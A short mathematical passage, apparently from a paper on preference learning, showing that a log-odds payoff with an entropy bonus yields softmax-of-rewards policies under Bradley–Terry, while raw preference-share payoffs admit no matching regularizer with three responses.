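The theorem doesn't cover regularized games, and some of them do match preferences. One example uses the log odds as the payoff, Ψ(t) = log(t/(1 − t)), and adds an entropy bonus with β = 1. Under Bradley–Terry, the payoff is r_i − r_j, so the opponent's choice doesn't affect the best reply, and each player chooses the softmax of the rewards. By the earlier conjugacy argument, the entropy bonus is the only regularizer that produces this result with the log-odds payoff. KL produces it only if the reference is uniform.

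With the raw preference shares as payoffs, no regularizer works once there are three responses. Matching would require the slopes of βΩ to equal

Σ_k π_i π_k/(π_i + π_k),

up to a term shared by all responses. Slopes of a single function must have consistent mixed second derivatives, which would require

(π_1 − π_2)/(π_1 + π_2) + (π_2 − π_3)/(π_2 + π_3) + (π_3 − π_1)/(π_3 + π_1) = 0

for every policy. At (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), the sum is −1/30.
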